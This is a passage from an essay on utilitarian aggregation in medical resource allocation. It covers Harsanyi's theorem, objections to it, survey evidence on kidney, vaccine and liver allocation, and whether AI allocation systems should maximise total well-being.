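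1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good. (Having no idea how they compare doesn't count as finding them equal.)
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
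4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, as long as the other 70 per cent is the same in both lotteries.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person who obeys all four axioms has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability). Conversely, anyone who always chooses by expected utility obeys the axioms.

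The numbers come from the person's own choices. Her best outcome has a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that she finds equally good. In a standard gamble, for instance, a patient who would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of death to end chronic pain gives living with the pain a utility of 0.9. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and the numbers describe only one person's preferences.

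People break the axioms in predictable ways. The French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function for money can fit both.

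Many decision theorists would answer that the axioms describe how a rational person chooses, not how people actually choose. Someone who sees the conflict in Allais's example may decide she made a mistake. But some people see it and stand by both choices, and then it matters whether they have a good reason.

### From the axioms to a sum

If these axioms also bind a planner who chooses for other people, they lead surprisingly close to utilitarianism. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), earlier utilitarians took it for granted that well-being should be added up, and John Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) conceded that the simple idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities had not survived economists'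 criticism, but he then derived a sum from assumptions that look much weaker.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms, and so does the planner's ranking of what is better overall. The planner also respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, she ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, she ranks it higher. It follows that the planner's ranking fits the formula

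W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a₃U₃ + …

where W is the planner's value for an outcome, each U is one person's utility and each a is a positive weight.

A case with two patients shows why. Ann and Bob both need a drug, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The planner gives a value of 0 to treating neither of them, a to treating only Ann and b to treating only Bob. To find the value of treating both, compare two lotteries. In one, a coin toss decides which of them gets the drug. In the other, it decides whether both get it or neither does. Ann has an even chance of treatment in both lotteries, and so does Bob, so neither has any reason to prefer one to the other. Because the planner respects unanimity, she must find them equally good too:

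½a + ½b = ½W(both) + ½ × 0

So W(both) = a + b, meaning that the value of treating both is the value of treating Ann plus the value of treating Bob, with no bonus for treating them alike. The general proof extends this to any number of people and outcomes. Mixing two lotteries averages both each person's utility and the planner's value, and only a weighted sum always preserves this averaging.

An egalitarian would object to the comparison between the lotteries. If the coin decides which patient gets the drug, one is certain to end up worse off than the other, whereas if it decides whether both or neither get it, they are certain to end up equal. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the second lottery, and as Greaves notes, this is a principled reason to reject the unanimity condition for lotteries. A utilitarian can reply that neither Ann nor Bob gains anything from that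 preference, so it is hard to say whom the planner would be helping. This reply is strong, but it works only if benefits to individuals are all that matter, which such an egalitarian denies.

The online essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes from the theorem that the utility function of a well-designed AI should have no separate term for equality. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.) It argues that the intuition in favour of equality is less trustworthy than the axioms. This dismisses the intuition too quickly, because unanimity over lotteries seems obvious only until someone points out what it implies for Ann and Bob.

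### What the sum adds up

The theorem also does not determine the weights. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, so that the drug gives her 10 instead of 1, the planner can divide her weight by ten and rank every option as before. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until someone specifies how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Bob's, and the patients' choices between lotteries cannot settle that.

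Utility can also differ from well-being. Suppose Ann finds ten more years of life for certain exactly as good as an even chance of thirty years or none. Her utility for ten years is then half her utility for thirty. This may be because the first ten years would do her as much good as the next twenty, or because every year would do her the same amount of good and she just hates to gamble with her life. In the second case, a planner who adds up utilities gives extra value to the early years, and so favours people who would otherwise get few years, as a prioritarian would.

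Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark argued for decades that Harsanyi had proved that a planner's ranking can be written as a sum, but not that the terms in the sum are amounts of well-being. Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report.

Greaves defends Harsanyi against the charge that he confused utility with well-being. Before decision theory, she argues, nobody had settled what it would mean for one gain in well-being to be exactly twice as large as another. Words such as "happiness" and "welfare" could have referred to any of several scales that rank a person's outcomes in the same order. Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague idea precise, and the argument about whether his conclusion deserves the name "utilitarianism" is largely about words.

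This means Harsanyi made no mistake, but it gives utilitarians less than they may want. If the scale was open to choice, someone else could set it by asking people how good their years are, without mentioning risk. On that scale, the planner in Ann's case would be a prioritarian. *Harsanyi's trick* illustrates the same worry with trips, whose remoteness can be measured in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres. A ranking can't be a straight-line function of both, so a proof that seems to produce such a function must depend on a choice of scale.

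### One drug for two patients

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection to the theorem. He objected to requiring the planner to satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose there is only one dose of the drug, and Ann and Bob would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The planner can give the dose to Ann outright or toss a coin for it.

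| | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |

A planner who considers only total utility finds the two options equally good, so she has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought tossing was better because it gives Bob a chance. Many people share this view, and some would give up a benefit for it. In Kneer and Viehoff's case of the two snake bites, most respondents tossed a coin even though one choice would also have cured a headache.

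Diamond's objection applies to more than adding up utilities. A planner who thinks it equally good for Ann or Bob to have the drug must, by independence, think any lottery between those outcomes is just as good as either one. A prioritarian who looks only at how people end up faces the same problem, as does a follower of leximin, because whichever way a coin toss lands, one patient has the drug and the other has nothing. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces the criticism from Diamond to a fuller version by Sen in 1970. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that planners must follow the same rules of rational choice as everyone else.

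Utilitarians can also reply, more practically, that coin tosses have good effects. A hospital that uses them can't favour its friends, and patients may find bad luck easier to accept than being passed over. These are good reasons for a hospital to use coin tosses, but they don't explain why people would still toss the coin if the planner had no favourites and neither patient would ever learn how she chose.

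Suppose the coin lands heads, so the drug should go to Ann. The planner can now give it to her or toss again, which looks like the same choice the planner faced at the start. If tossing was better then, why isn't it better now? The natural answer is that Bob has already had his chance, but that depends on the history of the decision as well as on who ends up with the drug.

The best-known reply, which John Broome has defended, is that Bob going without the drug after losing a fair toss is a different outcome from Bob going without it and never having had a chance, so the planner may value the two differently. Suppose unfairness makes an outcome worse by 0.1. Giving the drug to Ann outright is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while tossing the coin is worth 1. The planner can therefore prefer the toss without breaking any axiom.

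Critics worry that if every awkward preference justifies a new description of the outcomes, no pattern of choice could break the axioms. Someone could defend the choices in Allais's example, for instance, by saying that winning nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed million. Broome would therefore distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Having had a fair chance passes that test without much difficulty. A remaining technical problem is that the theorem also requires the planner to rank impossible options, such as one in which Bob is certain to lose a fair toss.

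Another response is to change how much a chance of the drug is worth to the patients. Harsanyi assumed that half a chance is worth exactly half as much as the drug. Suppose the drug is worth 1 to each patient and half a chance is worth 0.6, perhaps because some hope is much better than none. The toss is then worth 1.2 in total, and a planner who adds up the patients' prospects will prefer it to giving either patient the drug outright. But people who dislike risk for its own sake may value half a chance at only 0.25. The toss is then worth 0.5 in total, and the planner should give the drug to either patient outright. More generally, a planner who accepts each patient's own view of a gamble should toss only if she dislikes inequality between patients more than they dislike risk. It would be odd if the case for a fair lottery depended on that comparison.

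Broome's reply is therefore better, but it is easier to accept for someone who believes in utility functions than for a utilitarian. If Bob never finds out that he had no chance, it is hard to see how his life has gone worse. The 0.1 then measures something other than well-being, so a planner who counts it has a utility function but is not a utilitarian.

### Whether people's answers fit together

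Diamond's respondent consistently follows a clear principle, but other people's preferences are harder to determine. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient mattered, then explained their choices in three comparisons between two patients.

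Half of the participants used cut-offs or similar adjustments. One cared whether a patient had any children but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two. Others counted children only if they were young. A utility function can easily allow for this, as long as it isn't a simple weighted sum in which every fact always has the same weight.

Other ways of choosing are harder to reconcile with a utility function. One participant chose by the years of life a patient would gain, and looked at dependants only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and consider three patients. Carl would gain 10 years and has three children, Dana would gain 13 and has two, and Eve would gain 16 and has one. Someone using this rule would choose Carl over Dana and Dana over Eve, because in each pair the years are close and the first patient has more children.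 But they would choose Eve over Carl, because she would gain six more years. These preferences form a circle, like the one that can arise under limited aggregation, so no utility function fits them. The interviewers didn't present such a trio, and the participant might well have changed the rule on seeing where it led. Still, the rule is a natural one, and people probably use something like it often.

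Another participant gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were alike in other ways. How much a patient's wait matters then depends on the other patient, so the patient has no fixed score. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether some fact mattered, and six were unsure of their judgements. Interviews with 20 people can't establish how common any of this is, but they reveal ways of thinking that a survey of choices would miss.

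*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured instability in a much larger group. Participants chose between kidney patients who differed in up to eight ways, in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covered 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

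On average, people departed from their own most common answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their most common answer roughly 35 per cent of the time, so participants weren't guessing even in the harder cases, but they were far from certain.

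Much of this instability is compatible with a stable utility function. If someone considers two patients almost equally deserving, a small lapse of attention can change their answer. Economists allow for such errors in the random utility model. But some participants seem to have changed more than such errors would explain. When the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, the models for sessions further apart tended to agree less, although the correlation was weak (0.12). Some people relied more and more on the fact they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act on people's considered views.

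How the options are described can also change the principle people use. Li, Vietri and colleagues (2009), in *How Do People Value Life?*, asked people to rate policies for allocating vaccines during a flu epidemic. When the policies were described in terms of lives saved, people judged them by the years of life gained, but when they were described in terms of lives lost, people considered how long the beneficiaries had already lived and gave priority to the young.

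Favouring people who would gain the most years and favouring people who have lived the fewest often lead to the same choice, since young people usually have more years left. The two principles conflict when a younger person is very ill. If a vaccine would give a 30-year-old ten more years and a 50-year-old thirty, the first principle favours the 50-year-old and the second favours the 30-year-old. A person who switches between the principles when the question is reworded ranks the same policies differently, and no single utility function for the policies' results can fit both rankings.

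This is stronger evidence against a utility function than the changing answers about kidneys, because random error doesn't explain it. Broome counts fair and unfair tosses as different outcomes, and one could do the same with "saved" and "lost", but nobody has a good reason to care which word a researcher used when the same people live and die either way. Each principle is respectable on its own, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one version's answers to the other's. It suggests that many people hold both principles and have never settled what to do when they conflict.

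### Why almost any ranking has a utility function

Someone who rejects the sum can still accept utility functions. Any complete, transitive ranking of a finite set of outcomes can be turned into a utility function by giving the lowest outcome a 1, the next a 2 and so on, with the same number for ties. In the earlier invented example, programmes A, B and C would gain 200, 250 and 300 QALYs. Someone who puts saving lives first and trivial ailments last can give A a 3, B a 2 and C a 1. She then maximises a utility function that ranks the programmes in the opposite order to their total QALYs.

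These numbers only give the order of her preferences, which isn't enough to determine how she should choose between gambles. If she wants to choose between gambles by expected utility, she also has to decide how much better A is than B, and her preferences must then obey continuity and independence. Someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of a death, however many trivial ailments taking it would cure, violates continuity. But anyone who can rank the possible outcomes can have a utility function for them, whatever her reasons for the ranking.

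Hibbard's main argument for what he calls utilitarian ethics for AI is that any ethical system that ranks possible histories of the world completely and transitively can be expressed by giving each history a number. Even an ethics of rules can be expressed this way, by giving lower numbers to histories in which the AI breaks more rules, or more serious ones. The AI can then use the numbers to decide what to do when it can't avoid breaking some rule.

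The mathematics is right, but calling the result "utilitarian" is misleading. An AI that minimises its own rule-breaking isn't adding up anyone's welfare. Its score counts only the rules it breaks itself, so it would refuse to kill one patient even to stop two surgeons from each killing one, whereas a utilitarian would not refuse. It would still kill once to avoid having to kill twice later, so it doesn't match a strict constraint either. If every complete and transitive ranking counts as utilitarian, then even a miser is a utilitarian. Hibbard has given a good argument for writing an AI's goals as a utility function, but not for making that function the sum of well-being.

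He is also too quick to conclude that an agent needs a complete and transitive ranking to choose. A doctor who can't compare two treatments can still reject a third that is worse than both, and then ask the patient. Hibbard has a better point when he says that societies compare things like health care and education every time they set a budget. If people won't say how an AI should make such comparisons, something other than their preferences will determine them. But an AI built on answers like those in the vaccine study would have a complete ranking only because its designers chose which version of the question to ask.

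Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers attach to results they want. Roff argues that such a program reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges every act by the balance of pleasure over pain, but with reward in place of pleasure. Roff warns that people who build AI this way have committed themselves, without saying so, to a moral theory they might reject if they thought about it.

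One objection is that the "utility" in utilitarianism is not the "utility" in a utility function. Roff replies that the history suggests otherwise, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's concept has roots in Bentham's, but concepts with a shared origin can still differ. A program that maximises its own reward is closer to an egoist than to a utilitarian, who counts everybody's pleasure equally. What the program does for people depends entirely on what its designers reward. If they made the reward equal to the health of the worst-off patient, the program would pursue a goal that utilitarians reject.

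Roff's warning is still useful, because a common way of setting up reinforcement learning does add things up. The program usually maximises a total of the form

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose a hospital program treats one patient at each step and its reward is the health that patient gains. Apart from the discount, its total reward is the sum of all the patients' gains. Its designers have adopted sum-ranking, perhaps without noticing. To give priority to the worst-off patients, they would have to adjust each reward for how badly off the patient was, and to follow leximin they would have to make it depend on how all the other patients had fared too. They can do both, so reinforcement learning doesn't commit them to utilitarianism, but the simplest choice of reward comes close.

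Roff also suggests relaxing the demand to maximise, so that a program can have "enough" reward. Designers could do this by capping the reward. The program would still be maximising a utility function, but not one like Bentham's, because he held that more happiness is always better.

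## From what people choose to what a machine should aim at

A moral principle can be right even if most people reject it. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, point out that utilitarianism was a radical theory in the nineteenth century, when much of the population had no vote, and that it played a part in the movements against slavery and for women's liberation. A survey at the time might have found little support for counting everyone equally. So people's refusal to maximise well-being in surveys is not enough on its own to show that a hospital's software shouldn't do it.

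Getting from the surveys to the software takes an argument, and a plausible one runs like this:

1. People's considered judgements reject the plain sum of well-being as the way to decide who gets treatment.
2. A system that makes decisions about people should act on principles they can reasonably accept.
3. The judgements in the first premise are not mere errors.
4. So the plain sum is the wrong target for such a system.

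The second premise belongs to the social contract tradition. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for instance, holds that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This requirement seems to matter more for software than for a single doctor, because a patient can ask another doctor for a second opinion, while a national ranking program applies the same rule to everybody.

### How considered the judgements are

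People disagree about who should be treated first. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models allocate organs, notes that earlier experiments found widespread disagreement and hesitation, even under controlled conditions. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) considered this variation important enough to design a program that draws its priorities from a range of people's views instead of fixing one set of weights.

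People can widely agree that the sum is wrong and still disagree about what should replace it. Someone who would toss a coin between two patients has little in common with someone who would always help the poorer one, except that neither is maximising. The more serious difficulty is that a survey answer given in half a minute is not what philosophers call a considered judgement, a view that someone holds calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from it. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for revising principles and judgements until they fit together, and an intuition against maximising may not survive that process. Most of the support for favouring the very ill disappeared when Peter Ubel spelled out what other patients would lose.

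Reflection does change some popular views. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* summarises an analysis by the ethicist Govind Persad and colleagues, who considered eight principles and rejected as unjustifiable two that many members of the public favour for organ transplants: waiting lists and treating the sickest first. They argued that waiting lists favour well-off people and invite corruption, and that treating the sickest first ignores prognosis and the patients who will be even sicker later. But they still accepted lotteries, priority for the young and rewards for past service alongside saving the most lives, so they didn't endorse pure utilitarian maximisation either.

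Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey that seems more favourable to utilitarianism, but it left out most of the things that lead people away from maximising. Members of the public decided which critically ill infant should get an intensive care bed. They widely supported saving the one with the better chance of survival, the longer expected life or the less severe disability, and they also supported saving the greater number. But newborns have no habits to be blamed for, no jobs and no dependants, and they have all lived for the same short time. Respondents also didn't have to weigh a baby's life against thousands of minor ailments.

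Professional philosophers have thought about this more than most people, and they remain divided. In a large 2020 survey, roughly three in ten accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. The first premise is therefore defensible only as the modest claim that most people who think hard about the matter, but far from all, conclude that the total isn't the only thing that counts.

### Prejudice and reasonable acceptance

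Letting the public choose a machine's principles could endanger unpopular patients. In the vaccine experiment, many respondents would have saved a working 75-year-old and let an unemployed 55-year-old die. In the kidney vignettes, most people favoured the patient with healthier habits even when the other patient would do just as well.

Utilitarians often treat such patients better than the public does. Savulescu and colleagues say that the NHS, like a utilitarian, generally disregards blame for an illness unless it affects the prognosis. They say utilitarians would also avoid ranking patients by social worth, except perhaps to prioritise essential workers in a pandemic, because powerful people could abuse the ranking to claim priority for themselves.

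People's stated principles may be less prejudiced than their choices. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, asked 172 people in Britain which facts about a patient should affect priority for a liver. Most said that past crime, gender, social disadvantage and future contribution to society were irrelevant. If the vaccine respondents think the same, some of them made choices they would reject as a general rule. But the liver respondents wanted to consider past as well as future drinking, so polling people on their principles would remove only some of the prejudice.

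A defender of the second premise can answer that the standard is what each person could reasonably accept, so the majority's view isn't decisive. An unemployed patient could reasonably reject a rule that puts her last. This is a good answer, but the argument now depends on whether the people who lose out under utilitarian maximisation have a reasonable complaint, which surveys can't settle.

In the earlier example of the three programmes, the ten people who die so that 30,000 others can be rid of a trivial ailment seem to have a very strong complaint. Scanlon's approach compares complaints one person at a time, so the complaint of each person who dies easily outweighs that of anyone who keeps the ailment. A utilitarian will again object that this ignores how many people are affected. Harsanyi's voter, who doesn't know which patient she will be, might reasonably agree to go by the total benefit.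 We can't settle this disagreement by appealing to what is reasonable until we say what makes a complaint reasonable, and most ways of doing so already favour one side.

People can also accept a principle they would not have chosen. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions* describes an experiment on redistribution between participants. Participants tolerated decisions that departed from their own ideals as long as the results fitted some established idea of fairness, but reacted very badly when they fitted none. If patients are similar, many who would vote against maximising might still tolerate it where they can recognise "do the most good" as the reason. They would probably find that reason harder to recognise in a decision to treat toenails before a fatal disease.

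Political legitimacy offers another way to understand the second premise. When people disagree about who should be treated, a public body needs a procedure that the public can understand and challenge, whichever principle it adopts. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that accuracy is fundamental to just outcomes, but that fair procedure also requires a system that can explain its decisions. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) urges designers to draw on political philosophers' work on local justice, which concerns how particular institutions share out scarce goods.

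The United States has tried to involve patients in such decisions. Data & Society describes a public meeting about revising the national algorithm that matches kidneys from dead donors to patients. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD. His speaking didn't by itself make the procedure democratic, but it let him argue about the rule before it applied to him. Patients can't do that if the rule is hidden inside a program.

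On this reading, a society could legitimately choose to maximise total good, provided that it chose openly. Savulescu and colleagues take almost the same position. They want governments to work out which option does the most good, so that a society that rejects that option for the sake of liberty or equality knows what it is giving up. They don't defend a purely utilitarian policy.

### Whether the judgements are biases

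Some utilitarians think the intuitions against their theory are more like optical illusions than evidence. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that people learn rules that usually work, such as "don't cause harm", and then apply them where they do damage. In an experiment he ran with Ilana Ritov in 1990, participants imagined a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill a few children itself. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the flu.

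Joshua Greene compares moral intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary scenes but are unreliable in unfamiliar ones. His brain-imaging studies linked the refusal to push a man off a footbridge to emotional responses. Peter Singer's evolutionary explanation is that for most of human history people could kill each other only at close range, so they evolved a horror of pushing and hitting but not of pulling switches. Singer sees nothing in this history that makes pushing morally worse.

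A bias of this kind may affect intensive care. Savulescu and colleagues note that doctors and families tend to find it worse to take a patient off a ventilator than never to start ventilation. As a result, pandemic guidelines concentrate on who should start treatment, and patients who look unlikely to survive may never be ventilated, though some of them would have done well. A trial of a few days would give doctors a more accurate prognosis, but they would have to be prepared to stop and give the machine to somebody else. For a utilitarian, stopping and not starting are equivalent when the results are the same, and it doesn't matter who arrived first.

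Debunking works well in cases like these because the intuition defeats the person's own aims. Parents who refuse the safer option want their child to live, and doctors who won't risk a trial want to save patients. Debunking works less well against judgements about fairness. Someone who gives priority to the poor, or tosses a coin between two equal patients, isn't making a failed attempt to maximise health, and an evolutionary explanation of our intuitions about pushing someone doesn't bear on either judgement.

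The philosopher Selim Berker raised a more general objection in 2009. A brain scan can show that people react to physical contact, but concluding that contact is morally irrelevant takes a separate moral judgement. Utilitarians also rely on judgements that evolution could explain, such as the belief that pain is bad.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek replied in 2012 that evolution would have favoured concern for relatives and allies, but hardly equal concern for every stranger on earth, so impartial benevolence is more likely to come from reason. This is probably the best utilitarian answer, and it helps explain why one should discount a preference for one's own family or country. But it supports only impartiality, not adding up people's welfare, since prioritarians and people who follow leximin are just as impartial as utilitarians. The third premise therefore holds up fairly well for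 judgements about distribution, but much less well for the difference between acts and omissions or for intuitions about enormous numbers.

### A standard for judging rules

Someone who accepts the first three premises can still doubt the conclusion, because "the wrong target" could mean that the sum is the wrong instruction to give a program, or that it is the wrong standard for judging how well the program does.

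Richard Hare distinguished two levels of moral reasoning in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules such as "don't kill" and "be honest". At the critical level, when they have time and good information, they ask which action, or which set of rules, would do the most good. Hare imagined an "archangel" who knew every consequence and could always think critically. Human beings can't always do that, so they need the simple rules.

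Savulescu and colleagues apply this to ventilators. If one kind of patient has a 90 per cent chance of recovery and another has 10 per cent, treating ten of the first kind saves nine people and treating ten of the second saves one. A patient who needs a ventilator for four weeks takes the place of four who need it for a week each. Their proposed rules therefore start with the chance of survival and the expected time on the machine. Doctors would consider length and quality of life only if there were still too few ventilators. They would then use a rough threshold, such as five years of life at normal quality, because estimating QALYs for each patient in an emergency would be slow and uncertain.

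They wouldn't use a rule of thumb for lockdowns, where a mistake could affect a whole country. Economists had estimated that a $1 trillion package to support the American economy while measures slowed the virus would cost between $75,000 and $650,000 per QALY. The usual upper limit in the United States is about $100,000, so the package might have been good value or very wasteful. The utilitarian advice at that point was to collect better evidence and be ready to change the policy.

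Two-level thinking can also support rules that look anti-utilitarian. Ignoring a severe disability when allocating a ventilator may sometimes mean saving the patient who benefits less. But a rule against discrimination could produce more well-being overall, because people with disabilities would have less to fear from hospitals. On this view, a designer could remain a utilitarian without programming the machine to maximise the plain sum of well-being.

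It is less clear how long that advice would hold for a machine. Hare recommended rules partly because people are slow, biased and tempted to make exceptions for themselves. Software is fast and has no personal stake in the outcome. It may still need rules because its data about well-being may be poor and because patients react to how it treats them. Better data would weaken the first reason, so a two-level utilitarian should then want the machine to follow fewer rules and calculate more. A permanent rule against discrimination would therefore need a different justification.

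Bernard Williams mocked "Government House utilitarianism", in which an elite knows the real aim and everyone else follows rules for reasons that aren't the true ones. A hospital would be in this position if it told patients that it ignored disability in its decisions because all lives are equal, while its managers kept the policy only as long as it raised total welfare. If the managers admitted this, patients might trust the policy less. The hospital could address the problem by publishing its reasons and making the rule very hard to change, as a legislature does with basic rights. That seems workable, but the rule would then function almost exactly like a constraint on maximisation.

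Savulescu and colleagues depart further from maximising the sum when they discuss tiny benefits to huge numbers of people. They suggest that policymakers could avoid the problem by adding up only comparable goods, for instance by counting only lives saved for at least a year. That would exclude the programme for trivial ailments. But it would also give up at least 50 QALYs compared with the maximiser's choice, which a utilitarian can accept only if the rule brings some larger benefit. The suggestion is a sensible practical compromise, but it resembles limited aggregation more than maximisation. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* (Cameron, Williams and colleagues, 2021) departs from the sum more openly, with a "dualist" consequentialism that weighs utility both for the population and for each individual.

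### Putting utility before equity

An eye-screening program from Singapore is a real case in which total benefit and equality conflict. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, which can lead to blindness. In tests it caught 100 per cent of the cases needing a specialist among Chinese patients, 99.3 per cent among Indian patients and 97.1 per cent among Malay patients. Malays make up at least a fifth of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3 per cent of those whom doctors refer to specialists for this condition.

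Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024), in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, argue that hospitals may use the program anyway. Its effect on inequality depends on why so few Malay patients reach a specialist. If the people who grade the photographs are biased, replacing them with the program would narrow the gap. If instead fewer Malays attend screening, for example because of lost wages or distrust, the program would leave that cause in place and add a small new disadvantage, lowering the Malay share of referrals from 7.3 to 7.1 per cent.

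Muyskens and colleagues think a hospital may use a biased tool if it reduces the influence of existing biases, or if it brings a significant health gain that all groups share, even unequally. They say human graders can miss up to 10 per cent of cases, so Malay patients would be better off with the program despite its bias. Elsewhere they describe the program and the graders as about equally sensitive, in which case the gain would come mainly from cheaper and faster screening. They also recommend making screening easier for Malay patients to attend, which would probably help those patients more than another two or three percentage points of accuracy.

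This argument is much weaker than pure maximisation. A maximiser would install a program that helped only the Chinese majority if that raised total health the most. Muyskens and colleagues say such a program would be harder to justify and might require compensation for the group that missed out. The actual program could be acceptable even under leximin, since it helps the worse-off group and no better version is available yet. The case counts against the view that a tool is unacceptable whenever it widens a gap. A Malay patient could reasonably reject that view herself if it meant losing her sight.

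She might still find it disrespectful to be given the less accurate test. Muyskens and colleagues doubt this, because the program would help more Malay patients get a diagnosis, and because common devices such as pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, also work less well on darker skin. The oximeter comparison isn't very reassuring, since people can object to those too. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* recommends that regulators state when, if ever, professionals may use a tool they know to be biased, and gives these two conditions as an example.

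### Whether people accept decisions by a program

Some utilitarians think using AI is a duty once it improves results. Armitage (2023), in *The utilitarian case for AI-mediated clinical decision-making*, gives the example of British patients who ring their GP at eight in the morning and get an appointment if they are lucky in the phone queue. A program could compare everyone's symptoms and put the most urgent cases first. That would very likely be an improvement, but it doesn't follow that the program should maximise total benefit, because ranking patients by need can produce a different order from ranking them by benefit, as it can with donated organs.

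Public acceptance matters to a utilitarian as well. Suppose a new program increased the benefit from each donated liver by 5 per cent, but people disliked it so much that donations fell by 6 per cent. Total benefit would be 1.05 × 0.94, or about 98.7 per cent of its previous level. In the survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 69 per cent found AI acceptable in liver allocation, and 73 per cent disagreed that it would make them less likely to donate. About 10 per cent agreed, and if they acted on it, the lost donations could outweigh a gain of this size.

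People can find a program acceptable and still prefer a person. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of studies at the University of Essex on who should manage waiting lists for non-emergency care. In one, 300 people rated imaginary referral centres with between one and five stars for intelligence, empathy, impartiality and freedom from error. On a five-point scale of how appropriate it was for the centre to decide, human staff averaged 2.89 and computer programs 2.58. Giving a program five stars for empathy didn't close this gap, but a program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else did about as well as staff with three stars throughout.

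When 153 other people compared the two directly, they slightly preferred staff if both performed equally well, and preferred the program if it did better on any one of the three qualities tested. A further study of 310 people found the same pattern, whether the program followed fixed rules or made its own. The Essex results therefore show a mild preference for people, not a general preference for computers, and better performance can reverse it, at least when an independent panel is said to have confirmed that performance.

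Other experiments suggest that whether people prefer AI to human decision-makers depends on the comparison they have in mind. *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* reports that people considered AI more impartial than humans but still preferred humans to allocate scarce resources. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias. In the Portsmouth experiment, where the decision was about redistribution rather than patients, people preferred the algorithm.

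People may also trust programs for the wrong reasons. In the liver survey, 82 per cent thought AI would be less biased than humans, though a program that learns from past decisions can copy the biases in them. Johnson and Zhang's *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (2025) cites scholars' warnings that algorithms may make inequality look legitimate. Respondents to the liver survey also valued accuracy and impartiality more than being able to understand a decision, whereas some philosophers consider explanations essential to fair procedure. But these respondents were not waiting for a liver, and a patient whom a program has turned down may care much more about the reason.

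People can also accept a program as the decision-maker without accepting that it should maximise total benefit. Respondents in the liver study wanted it to consider survival and years of life gained, as a maximiser would, but also urgency, age and past drinking. They were divided over whether it should learn from earlier human decisions or work towards goals that people had written down.

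## What happened when health algorithms maximised one number

Since March 2018, an algorithm has chosen which British adult gets the first offer of most livers from brain-dead donors. Its main objective is to maximise the extra survival each liver would bring. Few real systems come closer to letting a maximiser choose between named patients, and this one has had problems for much of the time it has been in use.

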